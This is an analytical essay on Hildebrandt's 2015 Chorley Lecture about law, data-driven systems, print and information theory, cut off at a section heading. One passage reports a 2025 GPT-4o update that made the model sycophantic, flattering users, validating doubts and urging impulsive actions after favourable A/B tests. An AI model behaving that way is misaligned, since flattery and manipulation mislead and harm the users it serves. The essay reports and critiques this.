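# Mireille Hildebrandt's 2015 Chorley Lecture, "Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency"

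## What was the lecture, and what problem did it address?

*Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* is a work of legal theory by Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who also holds a chair in a computer science institute. It began as a lecture at the London School of Economics (LSE) in June 2015, and the *Modern Law Review*, a British law journal, published the written version in January 2016. It is about what happens to law once systems that learn from data shape much of the environment people live in. Hildebrandt thinks that modern law grew out of written and printed text and may not survive a change of medium intact. She most wants to preserve the Rule of Law, under which independent courts can hold a government to its own laws and people can contest how officials apply those laws to them.

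The Chorley Lecture is the annual lecture of the *Modern Law Review*. It began in 1972, according to LSE's page for the previous year's event, *The Constitutional Imagination* (2014), and a version of each lecture becomes the lead article of the next January issue. It is named after Lord Chorley, who founded the journal in 1937 and edited it for over three decades, according to LSE's profile *Lord Chorley QC*. The 2015 lecture was scheduled for six in the evening on 18 June in the Shaw Library of LSE's Old Building, with free entry, according to a notice on the Inner Temple Library's website, *Modern Law Review 2015 Chorley Lecture* (2015).

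That notice still listed Hildebrandt as an associate professor of jurisprudence in Rotterdam. By the time the article came out, she was Research Professor of Interfacing Law and Technology at the Free University of Brussels (VUB). Both listed her as also holding the Chair of Smart Environments, Data Protection and the Rule of Law at Radboud University Nijmegen. VUB's *Mireille Hildebrandt* places that chair in Nijmegen's Institute for Computing and Information Sciences, and VUB's research portal dates it from January 2011. Her work in both fields accounts for much of the lecture's structure. She had been teaching law to master's students of computer science since 2011, and the lecture explains law to people like them in one part and information theory to lawyers in another.

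### Data-driven agency and the onlife world

Hildebrandt uses "data-driven agency" to mean a type of artificial intelligence that can perceive an environment and act on it by processing massive amounts of digital data. Some of these agents have bodies, such as drones, self-driving cars and companion robots. Others are software, such as search engines, smart energy grids and the auctions that decide which advertisement a web page shows. Hildebrandt repeatedly calls this agency mindless. Unlike a simple database, it changes something in its surroundings in response to what it detects there, often without anyone asking it to.

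She calls everyday life among such systems the "onlife world", a term she borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In this world, online and offline life are no longer separate. Smartphones, fitness apps and banks' fraud detection systems already operate in both, and engineers are connecting homes, vehicles, bridges, hospitals and offices so that software can monitor them continuously and adjust them without anyone noticing.

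The onlife world has a front end, which people see and use, and a back end, the largely invisible computation that runs it. Someone who uses a search engine sees a box and a list of links, while the software that ranked those links and the records of past searches it drew on are in the back end. Hildebrandt does not treat the back end as sinister in itself, and her examples of what it makes possible include robotic surgery, automated translation and traffic management, as well as military drones and behavioural advertising. The legal difficulty is that people lack access to the back end. Someone whose search results or prices have shifted slightly may not know there is anything to object to, whereas someone who receives a letter refusing a permit knows that somebody has made a decision and can object to it.

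Most of this relies on machine learning, which Hildebrandt defines by quoting Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), now a standard textbook. A program learns from experience E if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. *Intro to Machine Learning*, a set of course notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, gives the example of a program that learns checkers. The task is playing checkers, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is playing against itself. By this definition, a program that wins more games after ten thousand rounds of self-play than after ten has learned, regardless of what happens inside it.

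The same notes give a second example that is closer to Hildebrandt's concerns. The task is selling CDs, the measure is the number sold, and the experience comes from trying different locations and prices. The definition is the same, but the program now learns from how people behave. Hildebrandt draws attention to the word "experience" and the feedback loop it implies, in which the program acts, registers the result and adjusts.

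### A/B testing and people's reasons

Her main illustration of such a loop is A/B testing. The owner of a website prepares two versions of a page, A and B, with small differences in features such as the colour or position of a button, the font, the icons or the amount of text. Software sends half of the visitors to each version and records what they click on. The owner keeps the version that produces more purchases, or more of some other interaction that can be counted. If 10,000 people see each version, and 300 buy something from A and 400 from B, the owner keeps B and tests the next variant against it. Since software can run the whole cycle, it can test continuously, trying many small changes and how they combine.

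Hildebrandt presents A/B testing as one of the most pervasive applications of machine learning, which is a bit loose. A single A/B test is a randomised experiment and needs no machine learning. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), a paper on analysing many such tests together, describes them as online controlled experiments. If a team of designers reads the result and decides what to try next, the designers have done the learning. Her argument depends on the automated form, in which software also uses earlier results to choose what to show next. That form fits Mitchell's definition, with picking a version as the task, the share of visitors who buy as the measure, and the accumulated record of clicks as the experience.

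She also claims that A/B testing determines the design of most of the online environment, but her only support is a link to the website of VWO, a company that sells testing software. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* provides better evidence, at least for the largest firms. It reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Netflix and LinkedIn are among the companies that run thousands of experiments a year, and that some organisations run tens of thousands at once. It also reports that firms with hundreds of concurrent tests in a quarter still struggle to try out ideas quickly and get reliable results. The smooth, continuous loop that Hildebrandt describes was therefore still partly an aspiration in 2026.

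Nobody in this loop needs to know why anyone bought anything. The experiment identifies a cause, since chance alone decided who saw which page, so the change in design probably explains the extra sales. But a cause is not yet a reason, meaning an answer the buyer could give if asked. Hildebrandt argues that data-driven agents use a statistical estimate of what people will do and disregard their conscious intentions. She calls the next step pre-emption, in which a system acts on the prediction before the person has acted, usually without the person knowing. She asks why anyone who can predict and pre-empt people without considering their reasons would bother to inquire about them.

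The question draws on *The Human Condition* (1958), in which the political philosopher Hannah Arendt discussed behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains people through observable behaviour alone. Arendt worried more that behaviourism could become true than that it was false. Hildebrandt applies this worry to environments that respond only to behaviour, warning that people who live in them long enough might come to act in the automatic way the theory describes.

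The lecture doesn't distinguish the claim that the tester can ignore people's reasons from the claim that the tested design gets around those reasons. The first seems right, almost by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. Version B may have sold more because it stated the delivery cost clearly, which gave visitors an excellent reason to prefer it, or because it used a countdown clock with a made-up deadline. The test scores both improvements in the same way. The most defensible reading of Hildebrandt's point is probably that a system which optimises a measured response cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation unless someone builds that distinction into the measure.

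A later case supports this. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had found it slightly "off" before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well to it in A/B tests. The update had improved the measured response despite making the product worse. However, users noticed within days, complained and got the old version back, so the case doesn't quite fit the picture of hidden systems steering people without their knowledge.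 It helped that flattery appears in the front end, where anyone can read it. By contrast, a shopper who sees only version B of a checkout page can't compare it with version A.

Hildebrandt writes that once software controls physical surroundings as well as web pages, A/B testing "will surely move to our physical environment", and she names punishment and voting as two further areas. For punishment, she asks the reader to imagine courts trying out different sentences on convicted criminals to find which one best produces the desired future behaviour. She says this is not science fiction and cites a report by the news site FiveThirtyEight on risk assessment in sentencing. But risk assessment means predicting who will offend again, not assigning sentences experimentally to see what works. The report therefore supports a worry about prediction in criminal justice, but the sentencing experiment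 remains conjecture. For voting, she cites research by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson on whether search engines can shift voters' preferences. This research is closer to her claim, since a search engine could test rankings much as an online shop tests buttons.

### Affordances and the thesis

Hildebrandt connects all this with law through the concept of an affordance, which comes from the psychologist James Gibson. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, uses the word, which he made up, to mean what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". For example, a surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high, whether it is a ledge or a couch and whatever its colour. Because a child's knees are lower than an adult's, the same bench may afford sitting to one and not to the other. An affordance therefore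 depends on both the object and the creature, and it makes an action possible without causing it.

Both features matter to Hildebrandt. She says that to afford something is to make it possible, without causing or determining it, and this lets her avoid technological determinism, the view that a society's technology dictates its institutions. When she calls modern law an affordance of the printing press, she means that print made a certain kind of law possible. Gibson had already listed tools that leave marks on a surface, and so afford writing, among the important ones. Hildebrandt extends the idea to what a whole information infrastructure affords a legal system. Gibson's account fits web pages awkwardly, because he thought that people can generally see what things afford, as they see that a bench is for sitting on, whereas visitors can't tell by looking at a web page that it also lets its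 owner run an experiment.

Hildebrandt's thesis is that modern law deals in meaning and action, while data-driven systems deal in information and behaviour. Lawyers interpret texts, and they ask what a person did and how the law should classify it. When someone clicks a "buy" button, testing software adds one to a count. To a lawyer, the click may be the acceptance of an offer, which creates duties on both sides, and the buyer can later argue that the page was misleading. Hildebrandt fears there will be less room for such arguments as data-driven systems take over more of the environment, and eventually some of the work of law itself. She argues that if the Rule of Law is to last, lawyers will have to help computer scientists design these systems so that the people affected can still contest what the systems do.

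Much of this is conditional. She writes that lawyers "cannot take for granted" that law will keep its present form, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it won't. Her more immediate target is lawyers' general habit, as she sees it, of saying that nothing has "really" changed and that existing legal techniques can be extended to cover drones and smart fridges.

The lecture draws on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, because Hildebrandt regards them as the alphabet and grammar of the onlife world. She wants lawyers to understand how the people who build that world think. She twice denies that she is developing a mathematical or cybernetic theory of law, which she says would amount to other disciplines colonising law. Yet in the next sentence she calls modern law an early and highly successful example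 of a cybernetic approach to government, one that may be "on its last legs", so she uses the borrowed vocabulary to describe law as well as machines.

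## In what senses is law information, and why does print matter?

Hildebrandt borrows the word "information" more often than any other, and she uses it in two senses. She says computer scientists new to law will probably think of it as a body of documents and want a well-designed database with good search tools. She thinks this is partly right. Anyone can look up the likely legal consequences of hacking a computer or selling sensitive personal data, and lawyers spend much of their time on harder searches of the same kind. But the consequences they look up exist only because there is law.

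She explains the difference through the verb "to inform", which can mean passing on knowledge to someone or, in an older sense, giving form to something. Romans used the Latin *informare* for moulding clay, and Cicero and Augustine used it for shaping ideas in the mind. Both senses of the verb are still in use. A scholarly article on the presumption of innocence contains information about a series of human rights judgments. It may also inform the opinion that an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, writes in a later case. The article then becomes part of the opinion's reasoning rather than just a source of facts, though it doesn't determine the conclusion.

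### Words that change legal positions

Law informs in the older sense because legal norms attach effects to what people do. Someone who registers the deed to a house becomes its owner, and someone who causes damage owes compensation. Hildebrandt draws here on the philosopher of language J. L. Austin's work on performative speech, which does something instead of describing it. For example, when a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words make them married, provided the couple are free to marry and the registrar has the authority.

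She also cites the Thomas theorem, from the sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas, which holds that situations people define as real have real consequences. Robert Merton, who popularised the theorem, used the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. The theorem is a looser idea than Austin's. If a man believes he owns his neighbour's house, his belief may have real consequences, but it doesn't make him the owner, because legal effect requires rules about whose definition counts.

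The gap matters when Hildebrandt rewrites the theorem for machines, so that whatever data-driven agents define as real also has real consequences. A bank's software can block a customer's card without changing what the customer owns or owes. Graber (2021), in *How the Law Learns in the Digital Society*, gives a similar example, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between being obliged to do something and having an obligation to do it. Suppose copyright law lets a reader make a private copy of an e-book, but the software prevents it. The reader is obliged to do without the copy but has no obligation to. Hildebrandt accepts the distinction and ends the lecture by insisting that the force of law differs from the effects of computer code.

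Hildebrandt argues that legal effects are real even though people make them. She cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that an artificial lake is not an imaginary one. Dewey was writing about companies, which own buildings and lose lawsuits even though people invented the company as a legal person.

Practising law is therefore more than retrieving information. A program may accurately predict that a judge will grant a divorce, but the couple stay married until the judge grants it. Hildebrandt says that even attorneys' arguments in court have no legal effect of their own, though they may inform the judgment. Legislators, judges and officials produce legal effects, and so do private people when they sign a contract. Scholars who explain what the law means do not produce legal effects, although the people who decide cases may rely on their work.

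Two Dutch rulings that Hildebrandt mentions in a footnote show why this matters. In February 2014 the court of appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden held that an administrative decision made by software, without human intervention, did not count as a decision by the civil servant responsible for it. In June, after receiving information from the public prosecutor's office, the same court held in a similar case that such a decision could count as the civil servant's, because that official was responsible for the system. The different ruling did not require any change to the software. The court had to decide whether the software's output was an official act, which could not be determined by searching the output itself.

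### Guessing how others will read an act

People need to know about legal effects partly because they can't be sure how others will understand what they say or do. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann called this problem double contingency. Suppose a car owner emails a price to an interested buyer. The owner may mean it as a first bid in a negotiation, while the buyer takes it as a firm offer and replies "agreed". What the email means depends on how the buyer reads it. The owner had to guess at that reading when writing it, and the buyer has to guess what the owner expects. Each guess depends on the other, so neither person can be certain.

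Contract law makes some of these guesses safer. Both sides can find out roughly how a court would treat the exchange, and if they still disagree, a court can decide whether there was a contract. Hildebrandt says modern law provides this closure without removing the underlying uncertainty. Two good lawyers may disagree about the email, and the ruling that settles their dispute will need interpreting in later cases.

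Hildebrandt regards some of the remaining uncertainty as part of what makes people free, because others could pre-empt anyone they could predict completely. People also need enough stability to make plans, and she compares law's task to keeping a tightrope taut. The worry about data-driven agents is that prediction becomes one-sided. Software makes predictions about people from the traces they leave, but they can't see those predictions or anticipate what it will predict.

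"No access" is too strong. Many website owners pay consultants to work out how search engines rank pages, and some of the consultants are good at it. But this takes money and repeated trials. Someone who applies for a loan once, without knowing which facts about them the software used, has little chance of working out how it assessed them.

### From written rules to the Rule of Law

Law can only steady expectations if people know what it requires, and Hildebrandt thinks that putting it in writing also lets them question it. Someone who has grown up with a rule may obey it out of habit, never asking whether it is fair or even whether it applies. When people can't help obeying a norm because they are unaware of its influence on them, she says, they are subject to discipline, nudging or priming, and not to law. Writing puts the norm outside the people it binds, so they can examine it, compare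 it with other norms, and decide whether they object.

Reading a rule also means interpreting it. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but less clearly bicycles or an ambulance answering a call. The person who wrote the rule may be unavailable or dead, and if a park keeper and a cyclist read it differently, someone has to decide between them. If the ruler who made the rule also has the last word on its meaning, the text binds everyone except the ruler. Hildebrandt calls this rule by law. It has some value, since subjects can at least predict how their government will probably respond to what they do.

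Rule by law becomes the Rule of Law when an independent court can hold the ruler to the text. Hildebrandt describes this as a division within the sovereign. The legislature and the executive know that the courts will interpret what they enact and that this interpretation may bind them too, so they have to consider what expectations their rules will create.

She compares the arrangement to two children sharing a piece of cake, where one cuts and the other chooses first. The child who cuts will get whatever the other leaves, and so cuts down the middle. A government that expects an independent court to interpret its rules similarly has a reason to write rules it can live with. The comparison fits less well on motives, because the child who chooses wants the bigger piece, whereas a judge should have no stake in the outcome. Children can also share a cake this way without writing anything down,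 so the example explains why dividing power restrains the people who hold it, but not what text contributes, let alone print.

Hildebrandt also connects this history with the two senses of "inform". She writes that when the Rule of Law arrived, written law changed from mere information about the law into law that informs the consequences of what people do. This is hard to reconcile with her account of legal effect, since a deed could transfer land under an absolute monarch too. She probably means that the monarch could ignore the deed and make the transfer worthless, so a subject's title was worth no more than a prediction of how the monarch would behave.

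Most of the argument would work just as well for handwriting. Hildebrandt stresses that readers take in written text in sequence, which is as true of a manuscript as of a printed book. Roman jurists were interpreting written law many centuries before Gutenberg, and Magna Carta set limits on an English king in 1215. Print mainly added scale, because it could put the same text in front of many people in different places. According to *Parchment, Paper, Pixels*, a book on law and communication technology, literacy and print made it possible to distribute statutes and precedents widely. The book also describes a drawback that the lecture largely passes over. Legal texts can become static, and ordinary citizens may be bound by documents they scarcely understand. Those citizens can challenge a written norm only if they can find a lawyer to read it.

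### Is this technological determinism?

Hildebrandt denies that her view is technological determinism. In the lecture, she separates what print made possible from what it caused. She also says that her view "steers free of naive voluntarisms", presumably meaning the belief that people can have whatever law they like in whatever medium. In *Law As an Affordance* (2016), her reply to five reviewers of her 2015 book, she rejects economic, political and social determinism as well. She gives technology a little more influence in *Affordance*, a later note on the concept, where she writes that a technology may overdetermine its effect under some conditions and merely favour it under others, and that scholars should study which conditions lead to each.

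Hildebrandt's denial of determinism is convincing. Plenty of authoritarian governments print their statutes and keep their judges obedient, so print doesn't guarantee the Rule of Law. But her warning about the future depends on a different claim, that the Rule of Law needs text or at least benefits greatly from it. If courts could protect people equally well in any medium, moving away from text would be harmless. Rejecting determinism doesn't establish that claim, which needs historical evidence.

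Scholars had been arguing about that evidence long before the lecture. Katsh (1984), in *Communications Revolutions and Legal Revolutions*, called print a major force in shaping the modern legal order over five hundred years, and used this history to consider what video and computers might do to law. In *Communications Revolutions and Legal Culture* (2002), the legal historian Richard Ross reviewed two of Katsh's books and a work by Ronald Collins and David Skover. Ross placed these writers in the tradition of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and was sceptical of their approach. Outside law, scholars who thought a medium has much the same effects everywhere had been losing ground to those who thought its effects depend on the society using it.

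There are good reasons for the shift. Adrian Johns's *The Nature of the Book* (1998), which Ross cites, argues that printing alone did not make early books trustworthy, and that printers, booksellers and readers had to build that trust. Ross had also written about a debate from 1520 to 1640 over whether and how to print English law. Such a long debate suggests that the press did not transform law by itself.

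Ross wrote thirteen years before the lecture and wasn't answering Hildebrandt. The criticism still applies to her because she draws on the print historian Elizabeth Eisenstein and on Walter Ong, Jack Goody and Ian Watt, who made the kind of general claims about writing and print that had come under attack. As a partial check, Ross suggested comparing legal systems that are alike in most respects but differ in their means of communication, to see whether their legal cultures differ accordingly. This could reveal effects wrongly credited to print, as well as real ones that scholars have missed. The lecture makes no such comparison and refers readers to Hildebrandt's earlier work for the link between print and modern law.

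The argument would withstand most of these criticisms if it were limited to the claim that writing made rules easier to object to, because people could read them, and that nobody should assume the same of software. That is enough to support a warning, though it gives print a much smaller role than the lecture does.

### What affords what to whom

Calling law an affordance is odd because it is often unclear what does the affording and for whom, whereas both are clear when a bench affords sitting. Diver (2018), in *Law as a User*, argues that the concept stops being useful when lawyers leave these parts unspecified. Diver mainly criticises Ryan Calo, a law scholar who also reviewed Hildebrandt's book. Calo had written that a cannibal might think your body affords nutrition, but that criminal law says otherwise. Diver replies that the body affords nutrition whether or not the law allows anyone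 to eat it, and cites *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 English case in which the defendants had survived by eating another man's body and were convicted of murder.

Diver is kinder to Hildebrandt, who separates two claims in her reply to her reviewers. The first is that text and the printing press afforded society modern law, and the second is that modern law affords people legal protection. In each, she identifies what does the affording and who benefits. Diver complains that Hildebrandt uses the concept of affordance to diagnose the danger but largely drops it when she proposes remedies.

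Cohen (2017), in *Affording Fundamental Rights*, a review essay on the same book, extends the idea to rights. She argues that smart technologies continually mediate and pre-empt people's beliefs and choices, and that the usual language of fundamental rights leaves this out. To remain effective, she argues, that language must also cover affordances. Freedom of thought, for instance, mostly protects people against punishment for their opinions. A search engine doesn't punish anyone, but it can make some opinions much easier to come across than others. On Cohen's approach, that could also raise a question about rights. But every environment, including a public library, makes some things easier than others, so someone would have to say which differences infringe a right.

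Diver proposes treating law as a user of technology. Suppose a statute entitles customers to delete their accounts. A lawyer would then ask what affordances the company's website offers the law. The site might allow deletion, prevent it, or discourage it with six screens of warnings. This is a practical way to examine a design, in terms that designers already use. Diver justifies it by pointing to the power of designers, whose code takes effect at once, while a statute depends on someone to interpret and obey it. He even calls the designer of an online artefact "the true sovereign". But treating "law" as a user makes it no more concrete than treating it as an affordance did, and Diver had warned against building the analysis on abstractions such as "law" and "court".

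A case that Graber discusses also suggests that designers have less control than this. Facebook introduced its Like button in 2009. Two of its designers wanted to encourage friendly interaction, but the company came to value the button as a source of data for advertising. When other websites added the button, Facebook received data from their visitors, even those who had no account and never clicked it. In 2019, in a case between the retailer Fashion ID and a German consumer association, the EU's Court of Justice held that the retailer shared responsibility with Facebook for this transfer and had to get visitors' consent first.

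Graber uses the case to support a theory of how law learns. Following Max Weber, he argues that norms about a technology often begin in society as expectations about how it should behave, and that courts and legislators then turn some of them into law. The button's designers came to criticize what it had become, and activists took up their criticism. The case is weaker evidence for the theory than Graber suggests, because the court applied existing data protection rules and he doesn't show that the campaign influenced the judges.

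Graber is arguing with the German legal theorists Thomas Vesting and Karl-Heinz Ladeur, not with Hildebrandt. He cites her book once, for the phrase "pre-emptive computing", and a footnote objects to talk of "affordances of the law" without naming anyone. Vesting thinks that media are among the conditions that make law possible, which is close to Hildebrandt's view. Graber objects that Vesting and Ladeur treat computer networks as inseparable mixtures of the technical and the social, and so lose the ability to criticise what people have chosen to build. This objection applies less to Hildebrandt, since she wants lawyers to question those choices. The Like button case doesn't test her argument about print either, because although the technology in dispute was new, the court was still interpreting a written statute and giving its reasons in a written judgment.

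## What does the lecture take from information theory, and does the mathematics carry the argument?

Hildebrandt bases her claims about print on history, but she begins her account of the medium now displacing it with telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948), who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked how fast and how accurately a system could reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He accepted that messages often have meaning but considered this irrelevant to the engineering problem. The important point for the engineer is that each message comes from a set of possible messages, because the equipment has to work for all of them.

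The lecture describes Shannon's measure only in words. The formulas show that this description is mostly right but wrong on an important point.

### How much information is in a ruling?

An outcome with probability p yields −log₂ p bits of information when it occurs, a quantity called its surprisal. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord and the court must rule for one of them. A ruling that was certain yields 0 bits, one that had a one-in-two chance yields 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

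Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where Σ means summing over all outcomes. If the tenant has a 90% chance of winning, a win yields 0.15 bits and a loss yields 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

| Chances of the two rulings | Bits from the likelier ruling | Bits from the other ruling | Entropy in bits |
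|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The logarithm lets us add the bits from separate cases. Two unrelated 50/50 cases have four equally likely pairs of results, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits, one for each case. Shannon also wanted the total to stay the same if a choice is split into stages. Suppose a court may dismiss the claim (probability 1/2), award damages (1/3) or order repairs (1/6), which gives an entropy of 1.46 bits. If the court decides liability first, that decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time it must then choose a remedy, at odds of two to one, which adds 0.92 bits. Half of 0.92 is 0.46, so the total is again 1.46 bits. Shannon proved that only this formula satisfies the staging requirement and two milder ones, though he thought its real justification was what engineers could do with it.

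The table explains the paradox that Hildebrandt reports. If she deliberately hits someone on the head with an iPad for no good reason, everyone knows she will be held liable, so the ruling contains no information. If nobody can tell whether a court will convict her for smoking in a public place, the verdict contains as much information as it can. This is strange only if "information" means knowledge. Shannon's measure is closer to news, because a ruling contains more information when it is harder to predict.

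Hildebrandt's smoking example doesn't quite fit the theory, however. She says we have no way of calculating the chance in that case, whereas Shannon assumed that people know the probabilities but nothing else about the outcome. A lawyer facing an entirely new kind of dispute doesn't know the odds, so calling them 50/50 would be a guess, and so would the resulting figure of 1 bit. New disputes are also where interpretation matters most, so the probabilities the formula needs are least available in the cases Hildebrandt cares most about.

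Hildebrandt is wrong to conclude that the better we can anticipate a hidden value, "the less information we have". Someone who can anticipate a ruling already has more information, so the ruling itself adds less. Shannon's treatment of noisy channels distinguishes what the receiver already knows from what a signal adds. He measures the information received as the uncertainty before a signal arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In his example, a source sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The receiver gets 919 bits a second rather than 990, because nobody at the receiving end knows which digits are wrong.

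A legal forecast works like a noisy channel. Suppose the tenant's case starts at 50/50, and a lawyer's forecasts are right nine times in ten whichever side is going to win. Hearing the forecast cuts the uncertainty about the ruling from 1 bit to 0.47, so the forecast supplies 0.53 bits and the ruling will supply the rest. Hildebrandt worries about systems that predict people well. Under Shannon's theory, such systems have a great deal of information about people, as her argument requires.

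### Redundancy in messages and in law

To explain compression, Hildebrandt imagines removing all the vowels and spaces from a text. They are redundant if a computer can restore them from the probability that one letter or word will follow another. She points out that some historical scripts had only consonants, and readers supplied the vowels.

Shannon defines redundancy as the fraction by which a source's entropy falls short of the highest entropy it could have using the same symbols. A source with four symbols whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits per symbol. If the four symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, so the redundancy is one eighth. An engineer can save that eighth by giving the most common symbol the code 0 and the others 10, 110 and 111. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting patterns up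 to about eight letters long. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them.

Removing vowels illustrates this only roughly, because some of the loss is permanent. "The state owns the house" and "the estate owns the house" both become "thsttwnsthhs", and a dispute over a will could depend entirely on which one was written. A proper compression scheme would keep enough signs to tell the two sentences apart.

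The example also shows why redundancy is useful, which the lecture leaves out. A reader can easily correct a misprint such as "estste" in the full sentence, but one wrong letter in the shortened version could make it unreadable. Shannon observed that telegraph companies could have saved about half their transmission time by coding English efficiently. They left most of the redundancy in, which let readers reconstruct garbled letters from context. Engineers can also add redundancy on purpose. Shannon describes a code, which he credits to Richard Hamming, that adds three digits to every four digits of message, enough to locate and correct any single error among the seven. Much of Shannon's paper is about when to add redundancy back, though Hildebrandt says that he concentrated on removing all redundant signs.

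She then argues that law needs its own "productive redundancy." Legal texts contain excess information that allows several interpretations, so judges can adapt them to unforeseen cases, and too much compression would destroy this flexibility. A footnote refers readers to the mathematical theory for the importance of redundancy. But the redundancy she describes is surplus meaning, which leaves open what the text requires. Shannon's has the opposite effect, because surplus signs narrow down what the sender could have written.

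Compression in Shannon's sense therefore doesn't harm interpretation. If a clerk compresses a statute into a zip file and opens it again, every ambiguity is still there. The harm she fears comes from rewriting. If a programmer turns the rule against vehicles in the park into a list of cars, lorries and motorcycles, he or she has decided, perhaps without noticing, that bicycles may enter, and nobody can recover the original rule from the list. That is a serious objection to some ways of putting law into software, but it doesn't depend on entropy.

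Some legal redundancy does resemble Shannon's. People traditionally write the amount on a cheque in both words and figures, so the amount is still readable if one is smudged. When a judgment gives reasons for its order, a slip in the order is also easier to spot. If Hildebrandt had used examples like these, the mathematics would have helped her show that efficiency isn't always a virtue in legal writing.

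### Wiener, prediction and control

In *Cybernetics*, published the same year as Shannon's paper, Wiener described information as a measure of how organised a system is and entropy as a measure of how disorganised it is, so that one is the negative of the other. Hildebrandt says this in a sense reversed Shannon's theory. She finds Wiener's version closer to common sense, since people usually think of information as organised knowledge.

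The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Wiener also wrote that if only one message is possible, the most efficient way to send it is to send nothing, and his unit of information, a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, is the same as Shannon's bit. In the tenant's case, Shannon's convention counts the 0.47 bits that the ruling can still supply, while Wiener's emphasises how much more orderly the client's knowledge has become. Changing the sign doesn't change any prediction about the case.

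The real differences between Wiener and Shannon concerned coding and meaning. *Wiener*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, points out that Wiener's work does not analyze how coding protects messages from noise. It also reports that his idea of information included meaning, which Shannon's did not. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the field, agrees that Wiener was readier to mix meaning with signs, but adds that science gained little from it. Hildebrandt writes that both men abstracted from meaning, which makes Wiener sound more like Shannon than he was.

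Hildebrandt mainly takes from Wiener the connection between information and control. He took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman", and a steersman who learns that the ship is drifting can correct its course. Hildebrandt then argues that if information means being able to predict a hidden value, someone who can predict people from a few traces of their behaviour may be able to manipulate them, especially if they don't know about the predictions. An energy company that knows a customer has little money can cut that customer's consumption by raising the price. An employer or insurer that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease in a person's walk can turn that person away.

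This has some basis in Wiener's work. During the war he had helped design apparatus to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. His 1948 book also described how advertisers and political parties used audience ratings and opinion sampling to find out what would make people buy a brand of cigarettes or vote for a candidate. Much of Hildebrandt's worry about A/B testing already appears there.

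But being able to predict something doesn't mean being able to control it, as astronomers can predict eclipses very well but can't change them. The energy company can affect its customer because it sets the price, and the employer can harm the applicant because it decides whom to hire. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the harm. An unreliable gait analysis gives the employer less information about the disease, but a healthy applicant whom it wrongly flags still loses the job.

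### Can a democracy be a cybernetic system?

Hildebrandt calls constitutional democracy one of the most successful cybernetic systems, although it existed long before the word "cybernetics". A government steers its population by making and enforcing rules. In a democracy, citizens also steer the government, by taking part in making the rules and by contesting in court how officials apply them. Feedback runs in both directions, so the success of those in control depends on the people they control.

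A council that raises its parking fines until fewer people park illegally, for example, is using feedback in one direction, much as a website owner does when testing two versions of a page. If drivers can vote the councillors out or ask a court to cancel an unlawful fine, feedback also runs in the other direction.

Wiener was much less optimistic about large societies, which he thought had remarkably few effective ways of keeping themselves stable. Small, close-knit communities did better because people who took advantage of their neighbours had to face them the next day. In large societies, the rich and powerful could escape public opinion, and he considered control over the means of communication the most important obstacle to self-correction. He also told friends who hoped his theory would help cure social problems that they were too optimistic. His account weakens the claim that democracy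 has been a great cybernetic success, but it gives some support to the warning that follows, since a few companies now run much of the infrastructure through which citizens communicate.

The vocabulary of feedback also leaves out what citizens are entitled to do. A dictator who commissions secret opinion polls, and lowers the price of bread whenever the results are bad, is responding to feedback from the population. The system might be very stable, but it gives citizens no rights against the government, such as the power to dismiss the dictator or win a case in court. Hildebrandt recognizes this and writes that people in a democracy are participants in self-rule and not objects of control. But she has to add that distinction from political and legal theory, because it doesn't come from cybernetics.

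In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book for general readers, Wiener reached a conclusion about law that is almost the opposite of Hildebrandt's. He too considered law a cybernetic problem, meaning the orderly and repeatable control of certain critical situations. He therefore wanted legislators and judges to make statements that ordinary people would interpret "in one way and in one way only". He thought that replacing one judge with another should make no material difference, and that a lawyer should be able to say with high probability what a court will decide. The courts he wanted would be near the bottom row of the table above, though he accepted that no legal system would fully reach this ideal.

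Wiener's best example is the land treaties between settlers and Native Americans. He says the hunting peoples who signed them had no concept of private ownership of land and meant to grant hunting rights. The settlers, on the kindest interpretation, thought they were buying the land. The ambiguity favoured the side with more people and more weapons. Hildebrandt says courts must prevent arbitrary interpretations, including those that rest on unequal power, but she cites Wiener's book without discussing his case for clarity, which is a good one. Open wording helps people who can get a fair hearing about its meaning, but it can be disastrous for everyone else.

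### Thought vectors and the problem of "the same" meaning

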